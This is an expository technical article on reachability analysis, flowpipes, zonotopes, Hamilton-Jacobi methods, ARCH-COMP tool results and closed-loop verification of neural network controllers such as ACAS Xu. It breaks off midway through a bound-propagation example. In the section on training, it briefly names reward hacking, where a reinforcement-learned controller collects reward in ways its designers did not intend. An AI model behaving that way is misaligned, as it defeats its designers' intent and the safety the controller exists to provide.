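# Reachability analysis and barrier certificates for hybrid and nonlinear systems, and what becomes of their guarantees under neural network control

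## Hybrid systems, neural controllers and what a safety guarantee says

Reachability analysis and barrier certificates are two methods for proving that a physical system controlled by software cannot enter a dangerous state. Reachability analysis computes all the states the system can reach and checks that none of them is dangerous. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that has one sign on the starting states and the opposite sign on the dangerous ones, and no behaviour of the system can take its value across zero. Computer scientists and control engineers have worked on such proofs since the early 1990s, aiming to apply them to insulin pumps, aircraft, power systems and road vehicles. In most of that work, a person had written the control software and could explain its design. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable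 numbers set by training, and the older proofs need further work before they apply to it.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

Engineers call the physical system the plant. They describe it by its state, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds or temperatures, and by equations for how the state changes. These are differential equations if time is continuous and difference equations if it advances in steps. For a heated room, the state can be a single number, the temperature x. The controller uses the state to determine what action to take. In the heated room, it is a thermostat that turns a heater on and off.

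The plant and controller affect each other, forming a closed loop. The temperature determines when the heater switches on or off, which in turn changes the temperature. Safety is a property of the whole loop, not of either part. In the example below, the room would warm towards 50 degrees if the heater stayed on, but the thermostat keeps it from exceeding 22.

### The hybrid automaton

The thermostat is a small case of a hybrid system, one whose state both flows continuously and jumps between discrete modes. The usual mathematical model is the hybrid automaton, a graph whose nodes are the modes and whose arrows are the possible switches between them. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, uses this thermostat to illustrate the definition:

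| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Guard for leaving | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | dx/dt = −0.1x | x ≥ 18 | x < 19 | none |
| On | dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x | x ≤ 22 | x > 21 | none |

The flow is the equation that the plant follows while the mode lasts. The invariant is a condition that must hold for the system to remain in the mode. (This differs from an invariant set, a term used later for a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.) The guard is the condition under which a switch may happen, and the reset gives any sudden change in the variables at the switch. The thermostat needs no reset because temperature does not jump when a heater comes on. The controller of a railway gate might use a reset to set a clock to zero when a train approaches, then close the gate when the clock shows five.

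A guard permits a jump, and an invariant forces one when continuing to flow would violate it. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, its temperature follows 20e^(−0.1t). The heater may come on once the temperature falls below 19, after about 0.51 time units, and must come on when it reaches 18, after about 1.05. A trajectory is any sequence of flows and jumps that obeys these conditions, so a single starting state has infinitely many trajectories, which differ in when the heater switches on. The model leaves this moment open deliberately, because a real thermostat's sensor has limited accuracy. A proof that covers every switching moment between 19 and 18 degrees covers the real device as long as it switches somewhere in that range.

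### The safety question

Take a closed loop, a set X₀ of initial states, a set U of unsafe states and a time horizon T. Let a disturbance w, such as wind or sensor noise, vary freely within a bounded set W. The safety question is whether any trajectory that starts in X₀ reaches U by time T. The system is safe if none does:

x(t) ∉ U for every x(0) in X₀, every disturbance w with values in W, and every t from 0 to T.

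A guarantee of this form holds without exception when its assumptions are met. It no longer applies if a gust is stronger than W allows, the system starts outside X₀, or the plant does not obey the equations.

Testing cannot establish the claim, because the claim covers infinitely many initial states and disturbances. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a hybrid automaton with four modes and three variables from 5,000 random initial states, and only 6 runs entered one particular mode. A set of 500 runs would more likely than not have missed that mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

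The horizon T may be finite or infinite. A bounded-time proof is easier to get and is often enough, because some failures show up early or not at all, and some models have parameters that drift, so they shouldn't be trusted over long horizons. But it does not rule out failures after T. An unbounded-time proof needs a different kind of argument, typically an invariant set that contains X₀ and is disjoint from U.

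Safety also differs from reaching a goal. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time, writes safety as "always not U" and reaching a goal as "eventually G", where G is the goal set. In an example from *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), an office robot must never enter the conference room while it is occupied and must at some point visit the break room. A robot that never leaves the storage room where it starts meets the first requirement but not the second. One finite recording of the robot in the occupied room refutes the safety claim, but no finite recording can refute "eventually G" unless the requirement includes a deadline.

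Some requirements that do not look like safety requirements become safety requirements once the model has extra variables. In *HyTech*, a paper on an early verification program of that name, Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi wanted to show that a thermostat's heater runs for less than two-thirds of the first hour. They added a clock y for elapsed time and a stopwatch z that advances only while the heater is on. With both measured in minutes, the unsafe states are those with y = 60 and z ≥ 40, and the question is again whether any trajectory reaches them.

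### Why no algorithm settles every case

That stopwatch takes the model outside the class of timed automata, in which every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, meaning that some algorithm gives the right answer on every instance after finitely many steps, but it is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) works out where the boundary lies between the decidable and undecidable classes.

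Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata. "Rectangular" means that in each mode, each variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval, regardless of the other variables. For example, the water level in a tank might fall at between 2 and 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position, and rise at between 1 and 3 in the other. "Initialized" means that whenever a switch changes a variable's interval, it also resets that variable to a new value. The algorithm replaces each variable with a pair that tracks its lowest and highest possible values, then turns these into clocks, so an automaton with n variables becomes a timed automaton with 2n + 1. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the description, though the running time may be exponential.

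Reachability becomes undecidable if either condition is dropped. It is undecidable for timed automata with one added stopwatch, because the stopwatch can switch between rates 0 and 1 without being reset. It is also undecidable for automata in which all variables but one are clocks, the remaining variable runs at a different constant rate, and guards may compare variables with each other.

The proof uses clocks to simulate a two-counter machine, a program with two whole-number counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Henzinger and his co-authors store a counter value n as the clock value 2^(1−n), so 0, 1 and 2 become 2, 1 and ½. Decreasing the counter then means doubling the clock value, which a stopwatch can do. Time runs in rounds of four units, and every clock returns to zero when it reaches 4. At the start of a round, the clock c and the stopwatch z both show v. The automaton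 stops z until c reaches 4, which takes 4 − v units, then lets z run for the remaining v units, so z ends at 2v. To increase the counter, the automaton guesses half the value, doubles the guess and checks that the result matches. One mode of the automaton is reachable exactly if the program halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide halting, which no algorithm can do for every two-counter machine.

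One may object that the result is an artefact of infinite precision, because no physical clock can store 2^(−1000). Henzinger considers a version of this objection, that hybrid automata can detect an event at an exact real-numbered instant, which no real device can do. He answers that replacing single trajectories with bundles of almost identical ones leaves the theory much the same.

In practice the decidable class is of limited help because physical quantities rarely meet the reset condition. The level in the tank, for example, does not jump when the valve turns. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that reachability is also undecidable for nonlinear differential equations without switching, and for switching systems with three variables that move at constant speed in each region of the state space. Proofs for particular systems are still possible, but no procedure can succeed on all of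 them.

### Over-approximation and the answer "unknown"

Practical tools therefore solve an easier problem by computing an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is the set of all states the system can be in, from any allowed start under any allowed disturbance. An over-approximation contains the reachable set and may be larger. If it doesn't intersect U, neither does the reachable set, so this method is sound, meaning that it never classifies an unsafe system as safe. If it does intersect U, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the reachable set.

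The HyTech thermostat example shows the size of the effect. The thermostat keeps the temperature between 1 and 3 degrees, with dx/dt = −x + 5 while the heater is on and dx/dt = −x while it is off, in degrees per minute. HyTech could not handle rates that depend on x, so Henzinger and colleagues relaxed them to intervals of 2 to 4 degrees per minute when heating and 1 to 3 when cooling. The relaxed model has every trajectory of the original and many more, including one that always heats at the slowest rate and cools at the fastest. HyTech computed the relaxed model's complete reachable set in 73 rounds and showed that the model meets the requirement of less than 40 minutes' heating in the first hour. The tightest bound it could give was 36 minutes. Splitting the heating mode at 2 degrees and using narrower intervals in each half lowered the bound to 33⅓ minutes.

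The original equations can be solved by hand, and the true figure is about 23.3 minutes. The thermostat would therefore meet a requirement of at most 30 minutes, but neither relaxed model could be used to prove it. The tool would produce a trajectory that breaks the limit but that the real thermostat cannot follow. Further splitting would help, but it would add modes and lengthen the computation.

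Larger systems behave the same way. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe an analysis of an automated insulin pump attached to a model of a diabetic patient. For one setting of the pump's algorithm, the analysis proved that blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For another, it could not establish the bound, either because that setting is dangerous or because the over-approximation is too coarse. Falsification tools instead search for a single trajectory into U. They have had more success in industry, but failing to find such a trajectory does not prove that the system is safe.

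### What changes when the controller is a neural network

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer maps a vector h to h′ = σ(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a fixed function, called the activation, that is applied to every entry. The most common activations in control are ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. ReLU is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Tanh is a smooth curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. When the network is used as a controller, it is a function κ that takes the state x and returns a command u = κ(x).

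Training sets the weights, usually by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, engineers record the commands an expert gives in different states, and adjust the weights until the network's commands are close to the expert's. The expert may be a human operator or a slow planning program. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a plant or a simulator and receives a numerical reward for what happens, and a procedure adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. Manganaris and colleagues list the familiar weaknesses, which are overfitting to the demonstrations in imitation learning and, in reinforcement learning, reward hacking, where the controller collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. A more basic difficulty is that both methods improve an average over the states that came up in training, while a safety proof must cover every state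 in X₀ and every state reachable from it.

A neural network control system is a closed loop whose controller is a neural network. In the standard model, the digital controller reads the state only at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, computes u = κ(x), and holds that command until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold. Chen and Sankaranarayanan treat the computation as instantaneous, on the grounds that networks respond fast. Sample-and-hold makes the closed loop a hybrid system with a clock that resets every δ, even if the plant and the network are both smooth.

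The sampling period can decide whether the loop is safe. Give the HyTech room a heater with adjustable power, dx/dt = −x + u, and control it with a network of two ReLU units:

u = max(0, 2.5(3 − x)) − max(0, 2.5(1 − x)).

The heater runs at full power, 5, up to 1 degree, then tapers linearly until it is off at 3 degrees and above. With continuous readings, the temperature can never leave the band between 1 and 3 degrees, because it falls at the upper edge and rises at the lower one. If the controller instead reads the temperature once a minute, starting from 2 degrees, each correction overshoots more than the last. The temperature peaks at 2.95 degrees after nine minutes and 3.33 after eleven. A bounded-time proof that the temperature stays in the band up to T = 10 minutes would be correct, but the temperature leaves the band within the next minute. With a reading every six seconds, the same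 network settles at about 2.14 degrees.

This network is easy to understand because it has only three straight pieces, and its safety under continuous readings took one sentence to argue. A hand-designed control law usually comes with such an argument because the designer chose the law with it in mind. For example, an on-off thermostat keeps the room between two temperatures because it switches the heater at those thresholds. A verifier can reuse and check the designer's argument.

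A trained network comes with no such reasoning. A modest one with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units has 128 units that each either pass their input or output zero, which allows up to 2^128 combinations, each with its own linear formula. Most of these combinations occur for no actual input, but the analysis still has to determine which ones do. In principle, one could write the network as a hybrid automaton with one mode per linear piece, but it would have too many modes for most tools built for hand-written controllers. A tanh network is nonlinear everywhere, so it has no linear pieces to encode as modes.

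### Where the guarantee could come from

With a learned controller, it is no longer obvious which component the safety guarantee should rest on, and researchers have taken five approaches. Some analyse the whole loop with the network unchanged, which requires tracking the network's output closely enough at each sampling step. Others train a second function along with the controller, such as a barrier certificate, and base the guarantee on a program that checks this function. A third group uses logic to prove which actions are safe for the plant, independently of any network, and then checks the network against that rule. A fourth group doubts that large networks will ever be verifiable, and places a guard between the network and the plant to replace any command not known to be safe. A fifth group accepts a bound on the probability of failure instead of requiring safety in every case.

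## Reachability analysis: computing every state a system can reach

Analysing a whole closed loop means computing its reachable set, and engineers had good methods for this before neural networks were used as controllers. One popular method, set propagation, works like numerical simulation but moves a whole set of states at each step instead of a single point. It produces a flowpipe, a chain of over-approximations that covers the reachable set over a span of time. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) surveys these methods and dates the first tools for nontrivial continuous dynamics to the early 2000s.

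### One step of a flowpipe

Set propagation works best on linear systems, which have the form dx/dt = Ax + w, where A is a matrix and the disturbance w takes values in W as before. A system with a linear controller also fits this form, because the controller's command is a matrix times the state and can be absorbed into A. Without a disturbance, the state after a time τ is e^(Aτ)x(0), where the matrix exponential e^(Aτ) is the sum I + Aτ + (Aτ)²/2 + … . The same matrix applies to every starting state, so it maps the whole initial set X₀ to the set of states at time τ.

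In suitable units, the position x and velocity y of a mass on a frictionless spring obey dx/dt = y + w₁ and dy/dt = −x + w₂, where the disturbances w₁ and w₂ can each vary between −0.1 and 0.1. Without disturbances, the state circles the origin and e^(Aτ) is a rotation by the angle τ. Let X₀ be the box [−1, 1]² and let τ be π/4, an eighth of a turn.

The tool first multiplies X₀ by e^(Aτ), which rotates the box by 45 degrees. It then adds the disturbance's effect during the step using a Minkowski sum, written ⊕, which is the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. The tool's first estimate of this effect is τW, here a box that extends 0.079 in each direction. This box is slightly too small, because a push early in the step rotates along with the state, and the worst sequence of pushes shifts x by 0.1. The tool therefore adds a small ball to make up the difference.

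The result covers the states at the end of the step, but a collision could happen midway. To cover the time between, the tool takes the convex hull of the start and end sets, the smallest convex set containing both. The hull can still miss states because trajectories curve. The corner (1, 1) travels along an arc to (1.41, 0), and halfway there it lies 0.11 outside the straight line between the two points. So the tool enlarges the end set before it takes the hull. Halving the step reduces the 0.11 gap to 0.03.

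If E_α and E_β stand for balls of radius α and β, the whole computation is:

S₀ = hull(X₀ ∪ (e^(Aτ)X₀ ⊕ τW ⊕ E_α))

S_k = e^(Aτ)S_(k−1) ⊕ τW ⊕ E_β, for k = 1, 2, …, N − 1.

S₀ covers the first time interval, S₁ the second, and so on. Only S₀ needs a hull, because moving a set that covers one interval gives a set that covers the next. The union of all N sets contains every state reachable by time Nτ. If the tool carries out these operations exactly, the distance between the union and the true reachable set shrinks in proportion to τ.

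### Zonotopes and the wrapping effect

A computer has to store each of these sets, and a poor choice of shape can make the computed sets far too large. Suppose the tool can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and there is no disturbance. Turning the box [−1, 1]² by 45 degrees gives a diamond with corners √2 from the origin, and the smallest box around it is [−√2, √2]². The next step turns this larger box and encloses it again, so the sides grow by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps, a full turn, the true set is [−1, 1]² again, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long and an area 256 times as large.

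This growth is called the wrapping effect. Shorter steps make it worse. Sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees give sides 72 times too long, and the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink.

Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric convex set given by a centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, g_p. It consists of all points c + a₁g₁ + … + a_pg_p with each a_i between −1 and 1. The box [−1, 1]², for example, has its centre at the origin and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the tool applies it to the centre and to each generator. The 45-degree turn gives the generators (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which describe the diamond exactly, and after eight turns both generators return to their original values.

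Zonotopes also need little memory and computation in high dimensions. A box with 100 dimensions has 2^100 corners but only 100 generators, and to compute the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, one adds their centres and joins their lists of generators.

However, each sum makes the list of generators longer. The disturbance in the spring example adds at least two generators per step, and every later step multiplies all of them, so the total amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Tools usually limit the "zonotope order", the number of generators per dimension, by replacing a long list with a shorter one that describes a slightly larger set. Each replacement reintroduces some wrapping, so shorter steps no longer guarantee a smaller error.

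For linear systems with a constant A, a different order of computation removes the need for swaps. The tool carries the initial set and the disturbance separately, starting from Z₀ = S₀, V₀ = τW ⊕ E_β and Y₀ = {0}:

Z_k = e^(Aτ)Z_(k−1), V_k = e^(Aτ)V_(k−1), Y_k = Y_(k−1) ⊕ V_(k−1), S_k = Z_k ⊕ Y_k.

Only Y grows, and the algorithm never multiplies it by a matrix, so the amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of steps, with no loss of precision.

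This is usually still too slow beyond about 1,000 variables. Many requirements concern a single quantity, such as the temperature at one point, so tools compute only the set's support function in a chosen direction ℓ, which is the largest value of ℓ·x over the set. Krylov methods help further by approximating the effect of e^(Aτ) on one vector without forming the full matrix. Chen and Sankaranarayanan credit the tools SpaceEx and Hylaa with extending reachability analysis to linear hybrid systems with thousands of state variables.

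### Nonlinear plants

In a nonlinear plant, no single matrix maps every initial state to its later state, and the reachable set may stop being convex. The speed v of a coasting boat, slowed by drag, might obey dv/dt = −v². Suppose v starts between 0.9 and 1.1.

Linearisation replaces the equation with a linear one and bounds the error. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, works this way in its basic mode. Around v = 1, the right-hand side is exactly −1 − 2(v − 1) − (v − 1)². As long as v stays within 0.1 of 1, the last term lies between −0.01 and 0, so every trajectory obeys the linear equation dv/dt = −1 − 2(v − 1) + w, with a disturbance w between −0.01 and 0. The bound has to hold for every speed the boat passes through during the step, so the tool computes it on a somewhat larger range and checks that the set stays inside. At the next step it linearises again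 around the new centre.

The error term grows with the square of the set's width. If v can differ from 1 by 0.2, the bound is 0.04. A wide set adds a large artificial disturbance, which widens the set further. In plants where neighbouring trajectories converge, the convergence can offset this widening, but in others the flowpipe grows until it is too wide to be useful. One remedy is to split the initial set and analyse the pieces separately, though halving the range of each of seven variables gives 128 pieces. Another is to keep the quadratic terms and store the sets as polynomial zonotopes, which generalise zonotopes and need not be convex.

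Taylor models approximate the solution of the equation and leave the equation itself alone. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For the boat, with initial speed v₀, it could be:

v(t) ∈ v₀ − v₀²t + v₀³t² + I.

To find an interval I that is valid up to t = 0.1, the tool inserts a guess into the integral form of the equation, v(t) = v₀ − ∫₀ᵗ v(s)² ds, and computes the error interval of the result. If this new interval lies inside the guess, a fixed-point argument guarantees that the true solution lies inside the guess too. A guess of ±0.001 fails because the new interval extends down to about −0.0017, but a guess of ±0.002 passes, with a new interval from about −0.0019 to 0.0004.

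The polynomial keeps wrapping low because it records which later speed belongs to which initial speed, information that a box loses. The drawback is that it can have many terms, up to 1,001 for a polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables. Flow*, a tool built on Taylor models, was one of six entrants in the nonlinear competition described in the *ARCH-COMP20 category report*. It did not enter in 2026, but JuliaReach, a suite written in Julia, used Taylor models that year.

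### Crossing a guard

For a hybrid system, the tool computes a flowpipe in one mode and intersects each of its sets with the guard. It applies the reset to each nonempty intersection and starts a new flowpipe from the result in the next mode. It keeps a list of sets still to explore, skips any set that lies inside one it has already explored, and stops when the list is empty.

Intersecting a zonotope with a guard can lose precision. For example, the diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin intersects the guard x ≥ 0.5 in a triangle, which no zonotope can represent exactly because a triangle is not centrally symmetric. The smallest box around this triangle has twice its area. Althoff and colleagues point out that shorter time steps do not reduce this kind of error. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations on the coefficients a_i, represent such intersections exactly but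 require more computation.

A second difficulty is that the number of sets can multiply with each switch. A set takes time to pass through a guard, so several consecutive members of the flowpipe touch it. If 50 sets touch the guard at each switch and each starts its own flowpipe, three switches produce up to 125,000 flowpipes. Tools therefore enclose the 50 sets in one hull or box, which is larger than their union. Switches that depend only on a clock, as in a sample-and-hold controller, are easier to handle because every trajectory switches at a known time or within a known short interval.

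### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Set propagation takes the controller as given, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe set U and finds a controller as part of the computation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) credits the method with handling general nonlinear dynamics, treating bounded disturbances formally and having well-developed numerical tools.

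The plant obeys dx/dt = f(x, u, d), with control u and disturbance d. The function l(x) is positive outside U and zero or negative inside it; one example is the distance to an obstacle. By convention the final time is 0 and earlier times are negative. The value function V(x, t) is the lowest value that l takes between time t and time 0 when the control is chosen to maximize that value and the disturbance is chosen to minimize it. The disturbance has the advantage in this game because it can be chosen in response to the current control.

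If V(x, t) is positive, some control strategy keeps the system out of U whatever the disturbance does. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable set, from which the disturbance can force the system into U. The disturbance can also stand for another agent, such as a second vehicle (Mo Chen, 2019, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis I*, lecture slides).

The value function satisfies a variational inequality, with V(x, 0) = l(x):

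min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0.

The equation requires that neither term be negative and at least one be zero. The first term cannot be negative because the lowest value of l from now on is never above its present value. It is zero when l is already at that lowest value. When l will reach its lowest value only later, the second term is zero, and V stays constant along the trajectory as long as both players choose optimally.

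Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is p and its speed is v, with dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = u + d. The driver controls u, which ranges from −6 to 6 m/s², while slopes and wet patches contribute d, which ranges from −1 to 1 m/s². The unsafe set is p ≤ 0, so l = p. For any horizon long enough for the car to stop, the value function is V = p − v²/10. This V does not depend on time, and ∇V·f = −v − (v/5)(u + d). Under the best control, u = −6, and the worst disturbance, d = 1, this expression equals zero, as the inequality requires.

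At 20 m/s the car must start braking 40 metres from the wall. Ignoring the disturbance would give 33 metres, and a car that started braking there would crash on a bad slope. The method's controller applies the u that attains the maximum, which here is full braking. It needs to act only when V falls to zero, and until then the driver may do anything. Some run-time guards for neural networks use the same rule.

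Few plants have a value function that can be written as a short formula. For most, a program computes V on a grid of states. This limits the method to systems with few variables, because the grid grows exponentially with their number. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 values. Six variables need 10^12, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value, and ten need 10^20. Tomlin's *Towards Real-Time Reachability* presents a parallel implementation for graphics processors, but faster hardware does not change this growth. A thousand times more memory allows only one or two more variables. A grid solution is also approximate, and it lacks set propagation's built-in guarantee of over-approximation. A neural network can learn V without a grid, but the result then needs separate evidence that it is correct.

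### The tools in 2026

Reachability analysis has run on real machines for some years. The survey by Althoff and colleagues describes a modular robot that reprograms its own safety check each time someone reconfigures it and a BMW test vehicle that verifies its planned motions while driving. A provably safe office robot reached its goals 1.4 to 3.5 times faster than it could have under the relevant ISO standards.

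The best comparison of tools is ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which developers run their programs on shared problems and independent evaluators repeat the runs. The organisers do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two tools on eight benchmarks with linear dynamics. A separate report by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) covers neural network controllers. The table shows some of the continuous-time linear results, in seconds.

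| Linear benchmark | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | 1,193 | no result |
| The same block with a finer mesh | 1,000,000 | no result | no result |
| Clamped beam under a varying load | 2,000 | 68 | 869 |
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | 27 | no result |
| Powertrain with play in the gears | 51 | 227 | 0.009 |
| Spacecraft that may abort at any time in four hours | 4 | 239 | no result |
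| Brake with 1,001 clock-driven switches and timing jitter | 4 and a clock | 32 | 0.17 |

JuliaReach solved the heat problem with 125,000 variables in discrete time, checking the temperature only every 0.02 time units. With a million variables, storing the full matrix A would take eight terabytes.

The heat problem is easier than its 125,000 dimensions suggest. It has no disturbance or switching, and only the initial temperature of one heated region is uncertain, so the initial set is a line segment (a zonotope with one generator). The requirement concerns the temperature at a single point.

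The random systems are a better guide to what an ordinary user can expect, because developers cannot see them in advance and tune their tools to them. CORA solved all six, and its run times had little relation to the number of variables. It took 37 seconds for 100 variables and 27 seconds for 5,000, where it used a different algorithm. JuliaReach has no times for the three systems with 500 or more variables. The random systems are easy in one respect, however, because the generator ensures that undisturbed trajectories always settle quickly towards the origin.

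Switching can make the computation harder than thousands of extra variables do. CORA took 11 seconds for the spacecraft when the abort came at exactly 120 minutes, and 239 seconds when it could come at any time in the first 240 minutes. JuliaReach took under two seconds for an abort window from minute 120 to minute 145, but produced no result for a five-minute window that ended at minute 240.

CORA took 162 seconds to prove that a platoon of three vehicles meets a spacing requirement for unlimited time, even if the vehicles lose radio contact. It enlarged the reachable set at time 50 by 1% and checked that the flowpipe later came back inside the enlarged set. From then on, the system can only reach states that the flowpipe already covers.

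Nonlinear problems are much smaller. The competition's nonlinear report (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares six tools on seven benchmarks. The four tools that propagate sets took the following times, in seconds.

| Nonlinear benchmark | State variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey, with a guard that some trajectories only graze | 2 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
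| Chemical reaction with very fast and very slow parts | 3 | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | no result | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | no result | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme activity, widest initial set | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | no result | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic | no result | 299 | no result | no result |

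On the enzyme benchmark, DynIbex's running time and precision depended heavily on the size of the initial set. When each variable started within 0.01 of its central value, DynIbex finished in 12 seconds and bounded the fourth variable to a final range of width 0.01. When each could start within 0.1, it took 1,820 seconds and the final range had width 2.07, about ten times that of the initial range. JuliaReach gave a width of 0.031 for the same problem in under a second. The true range can be no wider than that, so almost all of DynIbex's range was over-approximation.

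Some of the times in the table are for different tasks. JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that vary over time, so in the car benchmark it treated them as unknown constants. Its proof took 32 seconds but does not cover a disturbance that changes direction. CORA took 152 seconds to produce a proof that does. For the coupled oscillators, Geretti and colleagues list 571 seconds for CORA but also write that numerical problems kept it from finishing in a reasonable time. The CORA developers had split the initial set into 13 parts and inserted two artificial guards by hand to keep the computed set from growing uncontrollably.

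The other two entrants do not propagate sets in the usual way. PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates, proved the enzyme model safe for unlimited time in 4.4 seconds, but it could not express the hybrid benchmarks. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, proved the same model safe for only the first 0.1 time units of the required 20.

On the power grid, the tools had to show that the generators return to their initial operating range after a bus loses power for 0.03 seconds. CORA succeeded by bounding the linearisation error separately on two halves of the model. Its developers chose this split using their knowledge of power systems. DynIbex covered half a second of the required five seconds.

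## Reachability analysis with a neural network in the loop

On one view, engineers should get the guarantee by leaving the trained network as it is and computing the reachable set of the closed loop that contains it. This needs no retraining or substitute controller, and the proof covers the commands the network would actually issue. However, early proofs about neural networks covered only the network, not the plant. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much this omits.

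ACAS Xu either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early prototype took each advisory from a large lookup table, which engineers compressed into 45 neural networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and computes a score for each of the five advisories.

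*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver for verifying properties of ReLU networks and tests it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The user specifies a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and the solver searches the region for an input that violates the property. It first applies the simplex method to the linear inequalities, ignoring the condition that each unit outputs max(0, z), and then repairs the units that violate this condition. It splits a unit into its two linear cases only when repeated repairs fail. If no case yields a violating input, the property holds throughout the region. For a range of encounters with an intruder directly ahead and approaching, the solver proved that the networks it checked never advise "clear of conflict". It also found inputs that violate some other properties.

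Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, asked whether aircraft that follow the advisories can collide. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so that every state in a grid cell received the same advisory. They then worked backwards through the cells from the collision states to find encounters that lead to a collision. Where this failed to prove safety, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system.

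The two results are compatible because an input-output property concerns one decision, whereas a collision results from a sequence of decisions and the motion between them. Likewise, an input-output property of the heater network described earlier holds no matter how often the controller reads the temperature, but the room leaves its safe band if the readings are a minute apart. Conversely, an input that breaks a property may be harmless if the closed loop never reaches it.

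A closed-loop analysis also has to handle parts of the system outside any single network. The ARCH-COMP report by Sasaki and colleagues includes VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that issues climb and descent advisories every second. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, so each advisory determines which network runs next. One set of states can produce several advisories, and the pilot can comply with an advisory at more than one acceleration, so the analysis has to follow every resulting branch.

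### Bound propagation

Each time the controller reads the plant's state, a closed-loop tool has to enclose the network's output over all the states the plant might be in. Deciding exactly what a ReLU network can output is NP-complete, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Bound propagation instead computes guaranteed but possibly loose bounds on the output by passing bounds through the network's layers.

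The simplest version passes intervals. If z lies between −1 and 2, then max(0, z) lies between 0 and 2, and the tool uses that interval in the next layer. A more precise version passes linear functions. For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, it uses

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. A unit whose input has a fixed sign is already linear, and so are the weights between layers, so neither needs an approximation. Substituting these bounds from the last layer back to the first gives a lower bound of the form a·x + b on the output, and a similar upper bound. Over a box of states, a·x + b takes its lowest value at a corner. The tool finds it by using the lower limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each variable with a negative one.

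The program α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds of this kind and adjusts their slopes α to tighten them. If the result is still inconclusive, it splits the problem into smaller ones, a procedure called branch-and-bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these subproblems at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply the program to control problems.

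### How a stable loop can appear to explode

Good bounds on the network's output are not enough. Take a plant with dx/dt = u and a sample-and-hold controller that reads x once per time unit. The state at the next reading is x⁺ = x + u. Let the network be

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x),

which equals −0.5x for every x. The state therefore halves at each reading, and from [−r, r] it moves to [−0.5r, 0.5r].

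Interval bounds put both ReLU terms between 0 and r, so u lies between −0.5r and 0.5r, which is the exact range of the command. The tool then adds this range to the range of x and gets [−1.5r, 1.5r], which is wider than the starting set. The sum includes the case x = r with u = 0.5r, although the network outputs −0.5r there. This error arises because the tool ignores how the command depends on the state, so a more precise bound on the network's range would not remove it.

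Linear bounds keep most of the correlation. With a lower slope of 0.5, each term satisfies

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5r and −0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5r.

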